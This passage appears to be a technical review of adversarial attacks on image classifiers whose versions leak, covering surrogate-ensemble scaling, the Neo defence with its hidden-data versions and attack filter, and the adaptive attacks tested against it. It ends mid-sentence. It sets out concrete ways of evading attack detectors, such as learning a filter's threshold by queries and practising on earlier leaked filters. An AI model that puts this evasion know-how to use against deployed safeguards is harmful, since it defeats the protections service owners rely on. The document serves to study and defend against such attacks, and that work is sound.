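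Liu and colleagues measured how attack success grows with the number of surrogates. They collected 64 public image classifiers as surrogates and chose seven targets with architectures not found among them. They tried to make the targets label 100 images as a cat, car, ship, deer or bird, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. They used randomly chosen groups of surrogates, doubling the group size from 1 to 64.

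The share of successful attacks (ASR, for attack success rate) followed a logarithmic law:

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Each doubling of the group added the same amount to the success rate, so going from one surrogate to two helped as much as going from 32 to 64. The slope α depended on the target's architecture, while C also varied with the attack's settings and the label the attacker wanted. The fitted lines missed the measured rates by roughly 5 or 6 percentage points, judging by the mean squared errors. With few surrogates, the results varied widely depending on which ones were in the group.

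If an owner's versions behave in the same way, the early leaks do the most damage. The second leak adds as much damage as the third and fourth together, and by the tenth, each new leak adds little.

The law also held for defended targets. With the full set of ordinary surrogates, success rose by more than 20% against adversarially trained models and by more than 30% against DiffPure, a defence designed to clean each image before classifying it. The number of earlier leaks would therefore still matter if the replacement were adversarially trained.

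These results also weaken the case for switching to a new architecture. Wang and colleagues' best targeted attack from a single surrogate succeeded 11.7% of the time across architectures, with a budget of 16/255. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, the strongest attack made three unseen networks label 58% to 79% of images "car" at half that budget. The two studies used different images, networks and attack methods, so the additional surrogates may not explain the whole increase. Still, an owner who switches architecture after a first leak should probably expect less protection from another switch after several leaks.

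The logarithmic law cannot hold indefinitely, because success cannot exceed 100%. If one surrogate gave a success rate of 10% and each doubling added 10 points, the law would predict 70% for 64 surrogates, 100% for 512 and an impossible 110% for 1,024. When Liu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, they had to cut the budget to 2/255 because the success rate quickly reached 100% with a larger one.

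The curve may also flatten well below 100% if the versions have little in common. In the worked example with a = 0.2, the first two doublings each add about 0.058 to the cosine, which would look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the doubling from 32 to 64 versions adds only 0.012. A good logarithmic fit over the first few leaks is therefore a poor guide to where the attacker's gains will stop.

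### Gradient conflict

Plain averaging can fail when the group is large. Liu and colleagues tested MI-FGSM, a method related to PGD that keeps part of its previous direction at each step, with groups of 1 to 30 surrogates. The more surrogates they used, the smaller the averaged gradient was after ten steps. With many surrogates, it fell almost to zero and the search stalled. They call this *gradient conflict*.

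In the worked example, which covers only one step, a shorter average gradient did the attacker no harm because they could scale it up to fill the budget. In a real search, the gradients change as the input changes, and the attacker may reach a point where any change that helps against some versions hurts equally against others. The average gradient there is close to zero and gives no useful direction, even if a better common attack exists elsewhere.

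Several methods reduce the problem. According to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), SVRE corrects the average for variation among the models' gradients, and AdaEA adjusts each surrogate's weight to reduce conflicts. CWA, which Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments, looks for inputs where the loss is flat and the best attacks on each model lie close together. Liu and colleagues found the logarithmic law only with methods of this kind. MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates but performed worse.

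Gradients probably conflict more when the versions have different architectures. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that gradients point in widely different directions in convolutional networks and vision transformers, two families of image model that focus on different areas of a picture. The attack it introduces combines gradients from both kinds of area, and beat two leading group-based methods by an average of 15.0% and 9.6%. An owner could make plain averaging harder by alternating between the two families, but this might not stop an attacker who uses newer methods.

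The choice of method can matter more than the number of models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a study of large models that process both images and text, a new attack succeeded 81.4% of the time with three surrogates. With one surrogate, it still succeeded more often than an older method did with three (46.2%).

Ding and colleagues tested their versions against an older attack that averages the losses, and they call for research on stronger attacks. Over 90% of their examples fooled every leaked version, so conflict between the versions does not seem to have stopped the attack from finding them. But an attack that fools every leaked version may not be the one that transfers best, so their measured success rates are better read as a minimum for what a skilled attacker could achieve.

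### How far the results apply to one owner's versions

The theorem requires independent draws from one distribution, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates do not meet this condition. The surrogates and targets are public models trained on ImageNet, and many of the surrogates belong to the same few families. The experiments therefore do not test the theorem directly.

Versions that one owner trains at random fit the assumption better. Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions for each task, each with its own random set of unrelated images, and picked both the leaked versions and the replacement at random from these. The replacement is as typical of the collection as any leaked version, so an attack that works on many leaked versions should tend to work on it too. As the number of leaks grew, the attacks overfitted less to each leaked version, as expected from the comparison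 with machine learning. The reduced overfitting also made the attacks harder for a filter to recognise.

A real thief will usually have only a few versions, and Liu and colleagues' results varied most in that case. The thief can make more versions without another break-in, using methods described in the 2026 review. LGV trains a model further at a high learning rate to produce several variants, and Ghost Networks randomly disables parts of a model. Variants made from the same stolen version are far from independent, so ten of them are probably less useful than ten separately stolen versions.

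The assumption fails when the owner chooses each new version because it differs from its predecessors. Ding and colleagues train a pool of 50 candidates, compute group-based attacks on all the leaked versions, and deploy the candidate on which the fewest attacks succeed. The replacement is not a typical draw, so an attack will work less well on it than the average loss on the leaked versions suggests. In the worked example, the owner would be looking for a version with an unusually small shared part, or one whose private part points away from the leaked average.

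The owner's gain depends on how much the candidates vary, and all 50 come from the same task data. Ding and colleagues also use PGD to choose among them, so the chosen version may be less resistant to an attacker who uses a different method.

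## Neo: replacement versions with a filter for old attacks

Shan and colleagues built Neo for owners whose classifiers leak. They consider it infeasible to train versions between which no attack transfers, so Neo screens the new version's inputs and rejects those that look like attacks computed on a leaked version. Attacks overfit to the versions they are computed on, so even an attack that fools the new version should fit it less well than it fits the leaked ones. Some attack methods try to reduce this overfitting by searching for flat regions of the loss, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) explains.

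### Making versions with hidden data

The owner needs versions whose losses are similar on ordinary inputs, so that the filter doesn't reject legitimate users, but different elsewhere, so that the filter has something to detect. To train such versions, the owner adds *hidden data* to each version's training set. Hidden data consists of secret images unrelated to the task.

Shan and colleagues illustrate the idea with CIFAR10, which has ten labels and no pictures of traffic signs. The owner might add a different kind of sign to each label, for example by labeling some stop signs "ship" and some speed-limit signs "cat". The network then learns that both ships and stop signs belong under "ship". For the next version, the owner picks other signs or moves the same signs to other labels. Reusing images this way helps with a task like ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels and so needs 1,000 kinds of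 hidden image per version.

Each label gets its own kind of image. If stop signs appeared under all ten labels, the network would have no consistent label to learn for them, and training could become unstable.

The owner trains each version from scratch, with the same architecture and settings, on the task data and hidden data together:

$$\min_\theta \left(\sum_{(x,y)\in \text{task}} L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l}\;\sum_{x\in H_l} L(\theta,x,l)\right)$$

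H_l is the set of hidden images for label l. The weight λ controls how much the hidden images count. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large value would make the network fit the hidden images but perform worse on the task.

In the experiments, the hidden images were faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. This GAN took 512 numbers, and similar lists gave similar faces. For each hidden distribution, Shan and colleagues chose a random list of numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 as the centre and drew many lists around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The resulting faces resembled each other but were not identical.

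They chose the centres at random and did not check which choices would reduce transfer. Ding and colleagues later changed this part of the design.

Random choice prevents a thief from guessing the next version's hidden data by trying every possibility. To estimate how many usable choices exist, Shan and colleagues gradually moved two versions' centres apart, measuring the distance as the sum of the absolute differences between their 512 numbers. The filter caught over 98% of attacks once this distance exceeded 0.4. Counting only centres whose numbers are all either −0.5 or 0.5, there are 2⁵¹² choices (roughly 1 followed by 154 zeros), and any two are at least 1 apart.

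The same measurement makes it unclear how much the choice of hidden data matters. A distance of 0.4 spread evenly over 512 numbers is less than 0.001 per number, far below the standard deviation of 0.3. Two versions trained on almost the same mixture of faces were therefore different enough for the filter. Perhaps any small change to the training run produces most of the required difference. A comparison with versions that had no hidden data and differed only in random seeds would help to settle this.

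The hidden data reduced accuracy only slightly. The table compares a standard model's accuracy on ordinary test images with the average over 100 versions.

| Task | Standard model | Neo's versions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| Skin lesions | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| Faces | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 77.9% |

Shan and colleagues put the largest loss at 0.6 percentage points, although their CIFAR10 figures differ by 0.7. These figures are averages across versions, with standard deviations of at most 0.5 points, so an owner who picks a version at random is unlikely to get a bad one.

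### Entangling the hidden and task features

A network may use one group of internal features for the task and another for the hidden images, which would make the hidden images useless to the filter. An attacker could then target only the task features, which all versions share, and avoid the differences that the filter needs.

Research on watermarks shows how readily networks separate ordinary training data from specially added data. A watermark is a set of secret inputs with unusual labels that an owner adds to the training data to later prove that a suspicious model is a copy of theirs. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on handwritten digits, some of which had a white square in the corner and a changed label. The marked digits activated different neurons from the ordinary ones, and fewer of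 them. When a thief copied the model by querying it with ordinary inputs, those neurons played little part, so copies gave the changed label for fewer than 10% of the marked inputs. After Jia and colleagues forced the network to use the same neurons for both kinds of data, this rose to more than 38% on average.

Neo borrows the tool that made this possible, the soft nearest neighbour loss. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, use it to measure how thoroughly groups of examples mix inside a network:

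$$\ell_{sn} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/\tau}}$$

Here xᵢ is the list of feature values that the network computes for example i, yᵢ is the example's group, and b is the number of examples. The temperature τ sets how much distant examples count. The fraction is the probability that a randomly picked neighbour of example i comes from the same group, where closer neighbours are more likely to be picked.

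Suppose an example has just two neighbours, one from its own group at a squared distance of 1 and one from another group at a squared distance of 4. With τ = 1, the probability is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or about 95%, and the loss is 0.05. If the two neighbours swap places, the probability drops to 5% and the loss rises to 3.05. Lowering this loss in training therefore separates the groups, and raising it mixes them.

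Whether an owner wants to raise or lower the loss depends on how they define the groups. Jia and colleagues treated marked inputs and ordinary inputs as two groups and raised the loss, which mixes them directly. Shan and colleagues appear to have used the labels as groups and lowered the loss, which pulls together everything labelled "ship", including the hidden images.

The second approach gives a weaker assurance. Frosst and colleagues point out that the loss can be low even when a class forms several far-apart clusters, as long as each cluster contains only that class. A network could therefore keep ships and stop signs in separate clusters and still have a low loss.

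### How the filter works

Version 1 has no filter, because nothing has leaked yet. Each later version has one that contains copies of all the leaked versions. For every input x, the filter goes through five steps:

1. Run x through the new version and note the label y that it assigns.
2. Compute the new version's loss on y.
3. Run x through each leaked version and compute its loss on the same label y.
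4. Subtract each leaked version's loss from the new version's loss and keep the largest difference.
5. Reject x if this difference reaches a threshold.

With i leaked versions, the quantity in step 4 is

$$\Delta_{\max}(x) = \max_{j=1,\dots,i}\left[L(\theta_{i+1},x,y) - L(\theta_j,x,y)\right]$$

A large positive value means that at least one leaked version fits the label much better than the new version. The filter takes the maximum because the attacker may have used only some of the stolen versions, and an average could hide a large gap on one of them. The calculation doesn't require the input's correct label or knowledge of the attack method.

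The owner sets the threshold using legitimate inputs from a validation set. They compute Δmax for each input and choose a false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs they are willing to reject by mistake. With 1,000 legitimate images and a false positive rate of 5%, they set the threshold so that the 50 images with the highest values are rejected. The owner repeats this after each leak, because the filter then has another version to compare.

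In this example with made-up numbers, versions 1 and 2 have leaked, version 3 is in service, and the threshold is 0.30. Each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a version gives to the label in the second column.

| Input | Label from version 3 | Loss, version 3 | Loss, version 1 | Loss, version 2 | Δmax | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a ship | ship | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | accepted |
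| Ship altered on version 1 to look like a cat | cat | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.80 | rejected |
| Similar attack that fails | ship | 0.36 | 6.91 | 1.61 | −1.25 | accepted |
| Similar attack that transfers very well | cat | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 | accepted |

All three versions fit the ordinary photo about equally well. The rejected attack has a gap of 0.80 to version 1 but only 0.29 to version 2, so a filter that checked version 2 alone would have let it through.

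The failed attack passes the filter, but it does no harm because version 3 labels the ship correctly. The leaked versions give "ship" a low probability, so their losses on that label are higher than version 3's and the differences are negative. (Shan and colleagues print this inequality reversed, apparently by mistake.) An owner who wants a record of failed attempts can look for inputs on which the versions disagree.

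The last attack gets through because version 3 gives "cat" a probability of 85%. A loss is never below zero, so Δmax cannot exceed the new version's loss on the label it chose. With a threshold of 0.30, the filter therefore cannot reject any input if the new version gives its chosen label a probability above 74%, since −ln 0.74 is about 0.30. It can catch only attacks that leave the new version less certain than the leaked one.

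An owner can also infer from the limit which legitimate inputs the filter will wrongly flag. These are images that the new version classifies with low confidence and an older version did not. In a skin clinic, they would probably include many ambiguous lesions, for which an automatic second opinion might be most useful.

### A lower bound for linear models

Shan and colleagues also prove, for a very simple case, that a gap must exist. They replace each network near the attack input x′ with a straight line, and the usual loss with the squared difference between the model's output and the attacker's desired value yₜ. The leaked model is F(x) = ax + b_F, the new one is G(x) = ax + b_G, and D is the distance between their intercepts. Because the slopes are equal, the two models have identical input gradients, which is the most favourable case for the attacker by the first-order argument about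 transfer.

The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let r = yₜ − F(x′) be the error that remains on the leaked model after the attacker has finished. The attacker has brought the loss there down to at most γ, so r lies between −√γ and √γ. Suppose the new line is higher by D. Its error on the same input is then r − D, and the difference between the two losses is

$$(r-D)^2 - r^2 = D^2 - 2Dr = D(D-2r)$$

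The gap is smallest when r is as large as possible, at √γ. Every attack on the leaked model therefore has a gap of at least

$$T = D\left(D - 2\sqrt{\gamma}\right)$$

If γ = 0.01 and D = 0.4, then √γ is 0.1 and T is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. In this worst case, the error is 0.1 on the leaked model and −0.3 on the new one, so the losses are 0.01 and 0.09. If all legitimate inputs have gaps below 0.08, the owner could separate them perfectly from attacks.

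The bound is uninformative when D is 2√γ or less. With D = 0.15 and the same γ, it equals −0.0075, so an attack could fit the new model better than the model the attacker computed it on. The versions must therefore differ by more than the attacker's imprecision. A more thorough attacker leaves a smaller γ, and the bound rises to D² as γ approaches zero, so in this simple case an attack that fits the leaked model more closely is easier to recognise.

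The theorem as stated is slightly more general. It assumes that r is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range and gives a gap that a share p of attacks will exceed:

$$T = D\left(D + 2\sqrt{\gamma} - 4\sqrt{\gamma}\,p\right)$$

Setting p = 1 recovers the worst case. With the numbers above and p = 0.95, T is 0.088.

The theorem also gives a condition under which no attack transfers, but this condition appears to be wrong. An attack transfers if its loss on the new model is at most γ′, a looser limit than γ. According to the theorem, no attack transfers when D exceeds √γ′ − √γ. But an attack's error on the new model can be anywhere from −D − √γ to −D + √γ, so the attack is certain to fail only if this whole range lies below −√γ′, which requires D to exceed √γ′ + √γ. The proof in the appendix has the same minus sign, but it shows only that some attacks fail when D exceeds √γ′ − √γ.

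Suppose γ = 0.01 and γ′ = 0.25. All attacks transfer when D is at most 0.4, and none do when D is above 0.6. According to the theorem, no attack transfers at D = 0.5, but an attack with r = 0.1 has an error of −0.4 on the new model and a loss of 0.16, below the limit of 0.25. If r is spread evenly over its range, half of the attacks transfer at this distance.

The mistake does not damage the filter, because the worst-case bound holds for every attack, whether or not it transfers. At D = 0.5, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.15. However, the attacks that transfer at this distance are those with larger r, which have smaller gaps. The formula with p describes all attacks together, so it would be too optimistic for this group.

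An owner cannot use the theorem to set a threshold. Real networks are not parallel lines, nobody knows D or γ for them, and the filter uses a logarithmic loss instead of a squared one. The theorem also assumes that the two models' losses are nearly identical on legitimate inputs, which only testing can establish.

### Results after one leak

Shan and colleagues tested the filter on four image tasks. For CIFAR10, they took 500 ordinary test images, computed attacks from them on one leaked version, and compared the gaps. For the ordinary images, Δmax was centred on zero and no higher than 0.5. It was consistently higher for the attacks, at about 1.62 for PGD and more for CW and EAD. They think that CW and EAD overfit more to the leaked version, which agrees with the role of γ in the linear case.

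A gap of 1.62 is surprisingly large. If the filter used natural logarithms, the new version gave its chosen label a probability of at most 20%, where the lowest possible value for the top label out of ten is 10%. Attacks that transfer as often as these did would normally produce more confident answers, so the experiments may have scaled the loss differently.

The next table shows the share of attacks that the filter caught when the owner accepted a false positive rate of 5%.

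| Task | PGD | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Skin lesions | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Faces | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

When the owner accepted only 1%, the filter still caught at least 98.9% of attacks. These percentages presumably leave out attacks that failed to fool the new version, since the filter is not meant to flag those. If so, and if the filter misses 0.7% of the 86.6% of attacks that transfer, about 0.6% of all attacks succeed.

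The result covers only one leak, but it is still useful because an owner who finds and fixes the security flaw that allowed the theft may never have another leak. However, the attackers in these tests did not try to evade the filter.

Two other groups have found that adversarial examples carry traces of the model used to compute them. Both studied providers who distribute several copies of a classifier and want to know which copy an attacker used. In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023) propose a way to identify the compromised copy from one attack. In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attach a unique "tracer" network to each copy and compare the tracers' outputs on the attack input. They report that this works with a wide range of architectures and datasets.

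This supports the premise behind Neo, although both groups marked the copies to make them distinguishable. An investigator's task is also easier than Neo's in one respect, because the investigator already knows that the input is an attack and only has to choose among the candidates. Neo has to pick out a few attacks from a stream of legitimate inputs.

Suppose a platform receives a million legitimate images a day and 100 attacks that would fool the new version. With the filter set to a 1% false positive rate, it would catch about 99 of the attacks and wrongly reject 10,000 legitimate images. At 5%, it would wrongly reject 50,000 and catch at most one more attack. After a single leak, an owner would therefore do better with the 1% setting, unless even one successful attack would be extremely harmful.

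## How many thefts Neo survives, and at what cost

After one leak, Neo's filter stops nearly every attack, but it becomes less reliable as a thief collects more versions. Shan and colleagues introduce the *number of breaches recoverable* (NBR) to measure how many successive leaks an owner can recover from. They count a replacement as a recovery if at most 20% of targeted attacks succeed against it with the filter running.

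### What the 20% limit allows

Shan and colleagues give two reasons for this limit. The first is that classifiers for many tasks, such as CIFAR10 and ImageNet, already mislabel close to 20% of ordinary inputs. Neo's versions do mislabel 22.1% of inputs for ImageNet, but the figure is 8.6% for CIFAR10 and 0.7% for faces. An ordinary mistake is also unlikely to produce the particular label an attacker wants.

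The second reason is that an attacker would need at least five attempts, on average, for each success. Five attempts may not be much of an obstacle. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
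| 0.6% (roughly the rate after one leak) | 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% (the limit) | 67% | 99% |

It is reasonable to assume independence when an attacker has many prohibited pictures and only needs to get any one of them past a moderation service. The assumption is less reasonable for a physician who needs one particular image mislabelled, because repeated attacks on the same image tend to fail together. An owner who cannot tolerate these odds can set a stricter limit, but this would lower Neo's NBR below the published figures.

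### Why more leaks wear the filter down

The filter works only if an attack fits some stolen version much better than it fits the new one. A group-based attack narrows this gap. It overfits less, so it fits each stolen version less closely, and it tends to fit the new version better because it relies on weaknesses the versions share.

For PGD attacks on CIFAR10, the gap fell from 1.62 with one leaked version to 0.60 with seven. Gaps for ordinary images reached 0.5 in the single-leak test, so with seven leaks there was little room for a threshold between attacks and ordinary images. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter caught 99.8% of attacks computed on one version but only 81% of those computed on seven.

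Ding and colleagues say that transfer between Neo's versions stays high, for example at 90%, as leaks accumulate. If 90% of attacks would fool the new version and the filter misses 19% of those, about 17% of attacks succeed. That puts a CIFAR10 owner only just inside the limit after seven leaks, and gives an attacker with five independent attempts a 61% chance of at least one success. The seventh replacement still counts as a recovery, but it offers much weaker protection than the first.

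### Results by task and attack

This table gives the average NBR at a false positive rate of 5%. The standard deviations range from 0.5 to 1.0.

| Task | PGD | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin lesions | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the CIFAR10 figure for CW is 9.7.) The owner does not know which method an attacker will use, so the PGD column is the one to plan by. Shan and colleagues think CIFAR10 has the lowest figure because its small images give an attack less opportunity to overfit to a particular version.

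Seven recoveries is far more than the rival methods achieved in the same tests, where each averaged fewer than two. Whether seven is enough depends on how often thefts happen. Intruders broke into Fireworks AI twice in one month, and at that pace an owner would use up seven recoveries in under four months.

### The price in rejected inputs

To raise the NBR, the owner has to reject more legitimate inputs. Against PGD, Neo could recover from about four leaks at a false positive rate of 0% and about seven at 4%.

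Even the 0% setting would reject some legitimate inputs, because it means only that no image in the owner's validation sample exceeds the threshold. If the sample has 1,000 images, about one new legitimate image in 1,000 will exceed the highest value in it. A service with a million legitimate queries a day would wrongly reject about 1,000 of them.

At a 5% false positive rate, the filter would wrongly reject 50,000 inputs a day, or about 35 a minute. If 100 attacks a day would fool the new version, the filter would catch 81 of them after seven leaks, so only about one rejection in 600 would be a real attack.

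The owner could have people label the rejected images. They would also label the attack images correctly, because the changes are too small to mislead a person. At 30 seconds per image, 50,000 images would take 417 hours, or a day's work for about 52 people. A clinic that classifies 200 images a day would have only ten to review. Neo is therefore much more practical for a specialised service with few users than for a large platform.

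An owner could begin at 1% and raise the rate as the thief's collection grows, rather than accept 5% from the start.

Defenders could also count rejections per account. At the 5% setting, a legitimate user who sends five unrelated images has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of having four or more rejected. An attacker who sends five images through a filter that catches 81% of attacks would usually have at least four rejected. Counting rejections would therefore make repeated attempts riskier, though less so where attackers can open new accounts cheaply. It would also flag some honest users who often submit unusual images.

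### Why stronger attacks are easier to catch

Neo did better against CW and EAD than against PGD, and its NBR rose when the attacker had a larger perturbation budget, even though defences usually do worse against stronger attacks. As in the single-leak test, Shan and colleagues attribute this to stronger attacks overfitting more to the leaked versions. They report the same effect when PGD runs for longer, but the evidence is weak because going from 10 steps to 100 raised the NBR by only 0.1 to 0.3, less than the typical variation between runs.

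"Stronger" here means a closer fit to the models the attacker already holds. An attack can also be strong because it works well on models the attacker has never seen, which should make it harder for the filter to detect. CWA, the method Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments, aims for this second kind of strength, but Shan and colleagues did not test it on Neo.

### Attacks adapted to Neo

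Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who know how Neo works. These attackers have everything on the breached server, the image generator that produced the hidden data, and 10% of the training data, but not the hidden data itself. Most of the attacks build on PGD, the attack Neo is weakest against.

One group of attacks is designed to fit the leaked versions less closely, so that the gap stays small. Some alter the image at random during the search, for example by resizing it or blanking out pixels, which lowered the NBR by 0.4 to 1.0. Others stop the search early or use cruder search methods. For these, the NBR stayed at 6.2 or above, mainly because few of the resulting examples fooled the new version at all.

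The most interesting attack in this group uses queries to learn the filter's threshold, then moves the example away from the best point on the leaked versions by a matching amount. Fewer than 36% of these examples transferred, but 37% of those that did got past the filter, so up to 13% succeeded overall. Shan and colleagues report that the attack lowered the NBR by less than one. They do not state how many versions the attacker held when they measured these rates. If the attacker held only one, the attack succeeded about twenty times as often as ordinary PGD. Such an increase would barely change the NBR, because 13% is still below the limit.

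In the second group, the attacker modifies the stolen versions to make new ones, hoping that attacks computed on these will not overfit to the originals. Three methods had some effect:

- Deleting some of a stolen version's parameters and retraining it on the attacker's small dataset lowered the NBR to 5.5. Deleting more than 30% brought it back up, because the modified version no longer resembled the new one.
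- Training a copy from the stolen version's answers lowered the NBR by up to 1.6. It worked only for CIFAR10 and faces, where the attacker could train a good copy.
- Making a stolen version "unlearn" the generator's images and then training it on new ones lowered the NBR by up to 1.7, to 5.4 on CIFAR10. On skin lesions it backfired, and the NBR rose by 0.8.

No single adapted attack came close to defeating Neo, but Shan and colleagues report no attack that combines the two approaches, for example by computing randomly altered attacks on home-made versions. They also describe no attack in which the thief practises on earlier leaks. Each stolen server after the first holds both a version and the complete filter that protected it, so a thief with several leaks can practise getting past version 5's filter using only versions 1 to 4, then apply what worked to version 6.

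### The record of earlier defences

Researchers who test their own defence often miss attacks that others find later. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the best-known cases. Carlini and Wagner got past ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more from 2018 to 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed were ineffective.

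One of them, the trapdoor defence described in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), came from a team that included four of Neo's five authors. Its detector recognises attacks by the "signature" that a trapdoor leaves in the network's internal activity. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports defeating the basic version in two and a half hours. The detector caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. The team had already tried an attack with the same formula, and Carlini could not explain why theirs had failed.

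The team added more randomness to the defence and acknowledged in the paper that tailored attacks broke the basic version. The next year, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked a version with randomisation in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They raised the attack success rate from the 2% reported in the original evaluation to 100%, using the same perturbation budget.

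Earlier attacks on detectors added two goals together, fooling the classifier and avoiding detection, and often used too much of the budget on one of them. Bryniarski and colleagues worked on one goal at a time and removed the part of each step that would undo progress on the other. The same method defeated three other detectors.

Neo has an advantage over these detectors because its filter compares the leaked versions with a new one that the attacker does not have. The attacker therefore cannot directly compute the filter's output or gradient, whereas Bryniarski and colleagues assumed that the attacker could compute gradients through both the classifier and the detector. But Carlini also defeated the trapdoor defence without knowing its secret signature, by estimating it from ordinary attacks on the network. A thief with several of Neo's versions could likewise use them to estimate how the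 next one will behave, since the owner makes them all in the same way.

Finding such attacks is also getting easier. In March 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 21% of 51 real implementations of defences, given only the paper and the code. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so an attacker today would probably need much less expertise. Shan and colleagues themselves think someone could probably design a more advanced attack that bypasses Neo. The published NBR is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what an owner can expect against a skilled attacker.

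### Tests by other researchers

No independent test of Neo seems to have appeared since 2022. Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Neo, retested it on CIFAR10 and confirmed that its filter becomes less effective as leaks accumulate. Their paper proposed a rival way of making model versions, which also works with Neo's filter.

*Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure* (Shin, Yun and Bae, 2026) contains the closest thing to an outside comparison. Its method leaves the original network unchanged and inserts a small module near the input. After each leak, the owner retrains this module on attacks computed from the leaked models. On CIFAR10, accuracy under attack stayed stable as the attacker's collection grew to 30 leaked models. Shin and colleagues contrast this with Neo, which they say lasted "at most 8 to 10 leakages", but they did not run Neo. They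 also measured how many attacked images the model still classified correctly, while NBR counts leaks until targeted attacks pass a 20% limit. The two results therefore do not show which method would last longer under the same conditions.

### The cost of keeping old versions

The filter runs every input through every leaked version, so each leak adds computation. On one graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR10 image took 5 milliseconds without the filter and 35 after seven leaks. For ImageNet, the time rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds. Both times are seven times the original, although running eight models one after another, the new version and seven old ones, should take eight times as long. An ImageNet service that handles a million queries a day, one at a time, would go from 3.6 hours of processor time to just over 25, which is more than one processor can supply in a day. The owner can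 shorten the delay by running the versions in parallel on several processors, but the total computation stays the same.

Neo's filter also needs access to the old versions, so they stay on the serving machine. Anyone who breaches it again gets the current version and all the earlier ones. This changes little for a single persistent thief, who already has the earlier versions, but it matters more when the thieves are different people. Suppose five unconnected intruders each break in once. With Neo, the fifth intruder gets five versions and can immediately compute the group-based attacks that weaken the filter, whereas they would get only one version if the owner had deleted each retired version from the server.

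Shan and colleagues considered a filter that needs no old versions. For each input, it would search near the input for a point where the new version's loss is low, and use that point to estimate how closely the input fits some other version. They rejected the idea because it relies on assumptions about the loss that may not hold and requires several gradient computations per input. An owner could instead keep the old versions on a separate, better-guarded machine that returns only their losses. This would slow each query slightly, but a thief would have to breach two machines to get all the versions.

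## How different versions must be: the linear case

Neo needs its filter because most attacks on the old versions also fool the new one. An owner would not need the filter if the new version classified all of those inputs correctly. Ding and colleagues study how close an owner can get to this in a simple setting, where each input is a point in a plane and each version is a straight line. Both kinds of transferability are then ratios of areas.

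### The task and the classifier

There are two classes, plus and minus, and the attacker wants the classifier to label a minus point "plus". A point's true class depends only on its horizontal position x and a small number δ, which is 0.1 in the worked example:

| Horizontal position | True class |
|---|---|
| x ≤ −0.1 | minus |
| −0.1 < x < 0 | plus |
| 0 ≤ x < 0.1 | minus |
| x ≥ 0.1 | plus |

The vertical position y runs from −30 to 30 and does not affect the class. No straight line can classify both thin strips correctly, so every version makes some mistakes. The training data contain no information about the strips, because the data fill only two discs of radius 1, with the plus disc centred on (100, 0) and the minus disc on (−100, 0). In general notation, the centres are (c, 0) and (−c, 0), and the limit on y is y_lim.

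Each version is a linear support vector machine (SVM), the line that separates the two classes with the widest margin. If a rubber band were stretched around each class's training points, this line would cut the shortest segment between the two bands in half at a right angle. For the two discs, it is the vertical line x = 0.

To make a different version, the owner adds one hidden point labelled "plus". The rubber band around the plus data stretches to include it, which changes the shortest segment and so moves the boundary. By Theorem V.1, any hidden point between the discs (|x| < c − 1 and |y| ≤ y_lim) determines the boundary, so the owner controls the whole classifier by choosing the point's two coordinates.

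Suppose the hidden point is at (v, w), and is closer to the minus disc than any other point inside the plus band. Ding and colleagues derive the boundary

$$y = -\frac{c+v}{w}\,x + \frac{v^2+w^2-c^2+\sqrt{(c+v)^2+w^2}}{2w}$$

A hidden point at (0, 20) gives a boundary with slope −5 that crosses the x-axis at −47.5. A hidden point above the axis makes the boundary slope down, and one below makes it slope up. Moving the point further left moves the boundary closer to the minus data. If the point is close to the plus disc, the nearest part of the band may be its straight edge between the point and the disc, in which case the boundary passes through the origin.

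### Transferability as a ratio of areas

The *attackable region* of a version is the set of minus points that it labels "plus":

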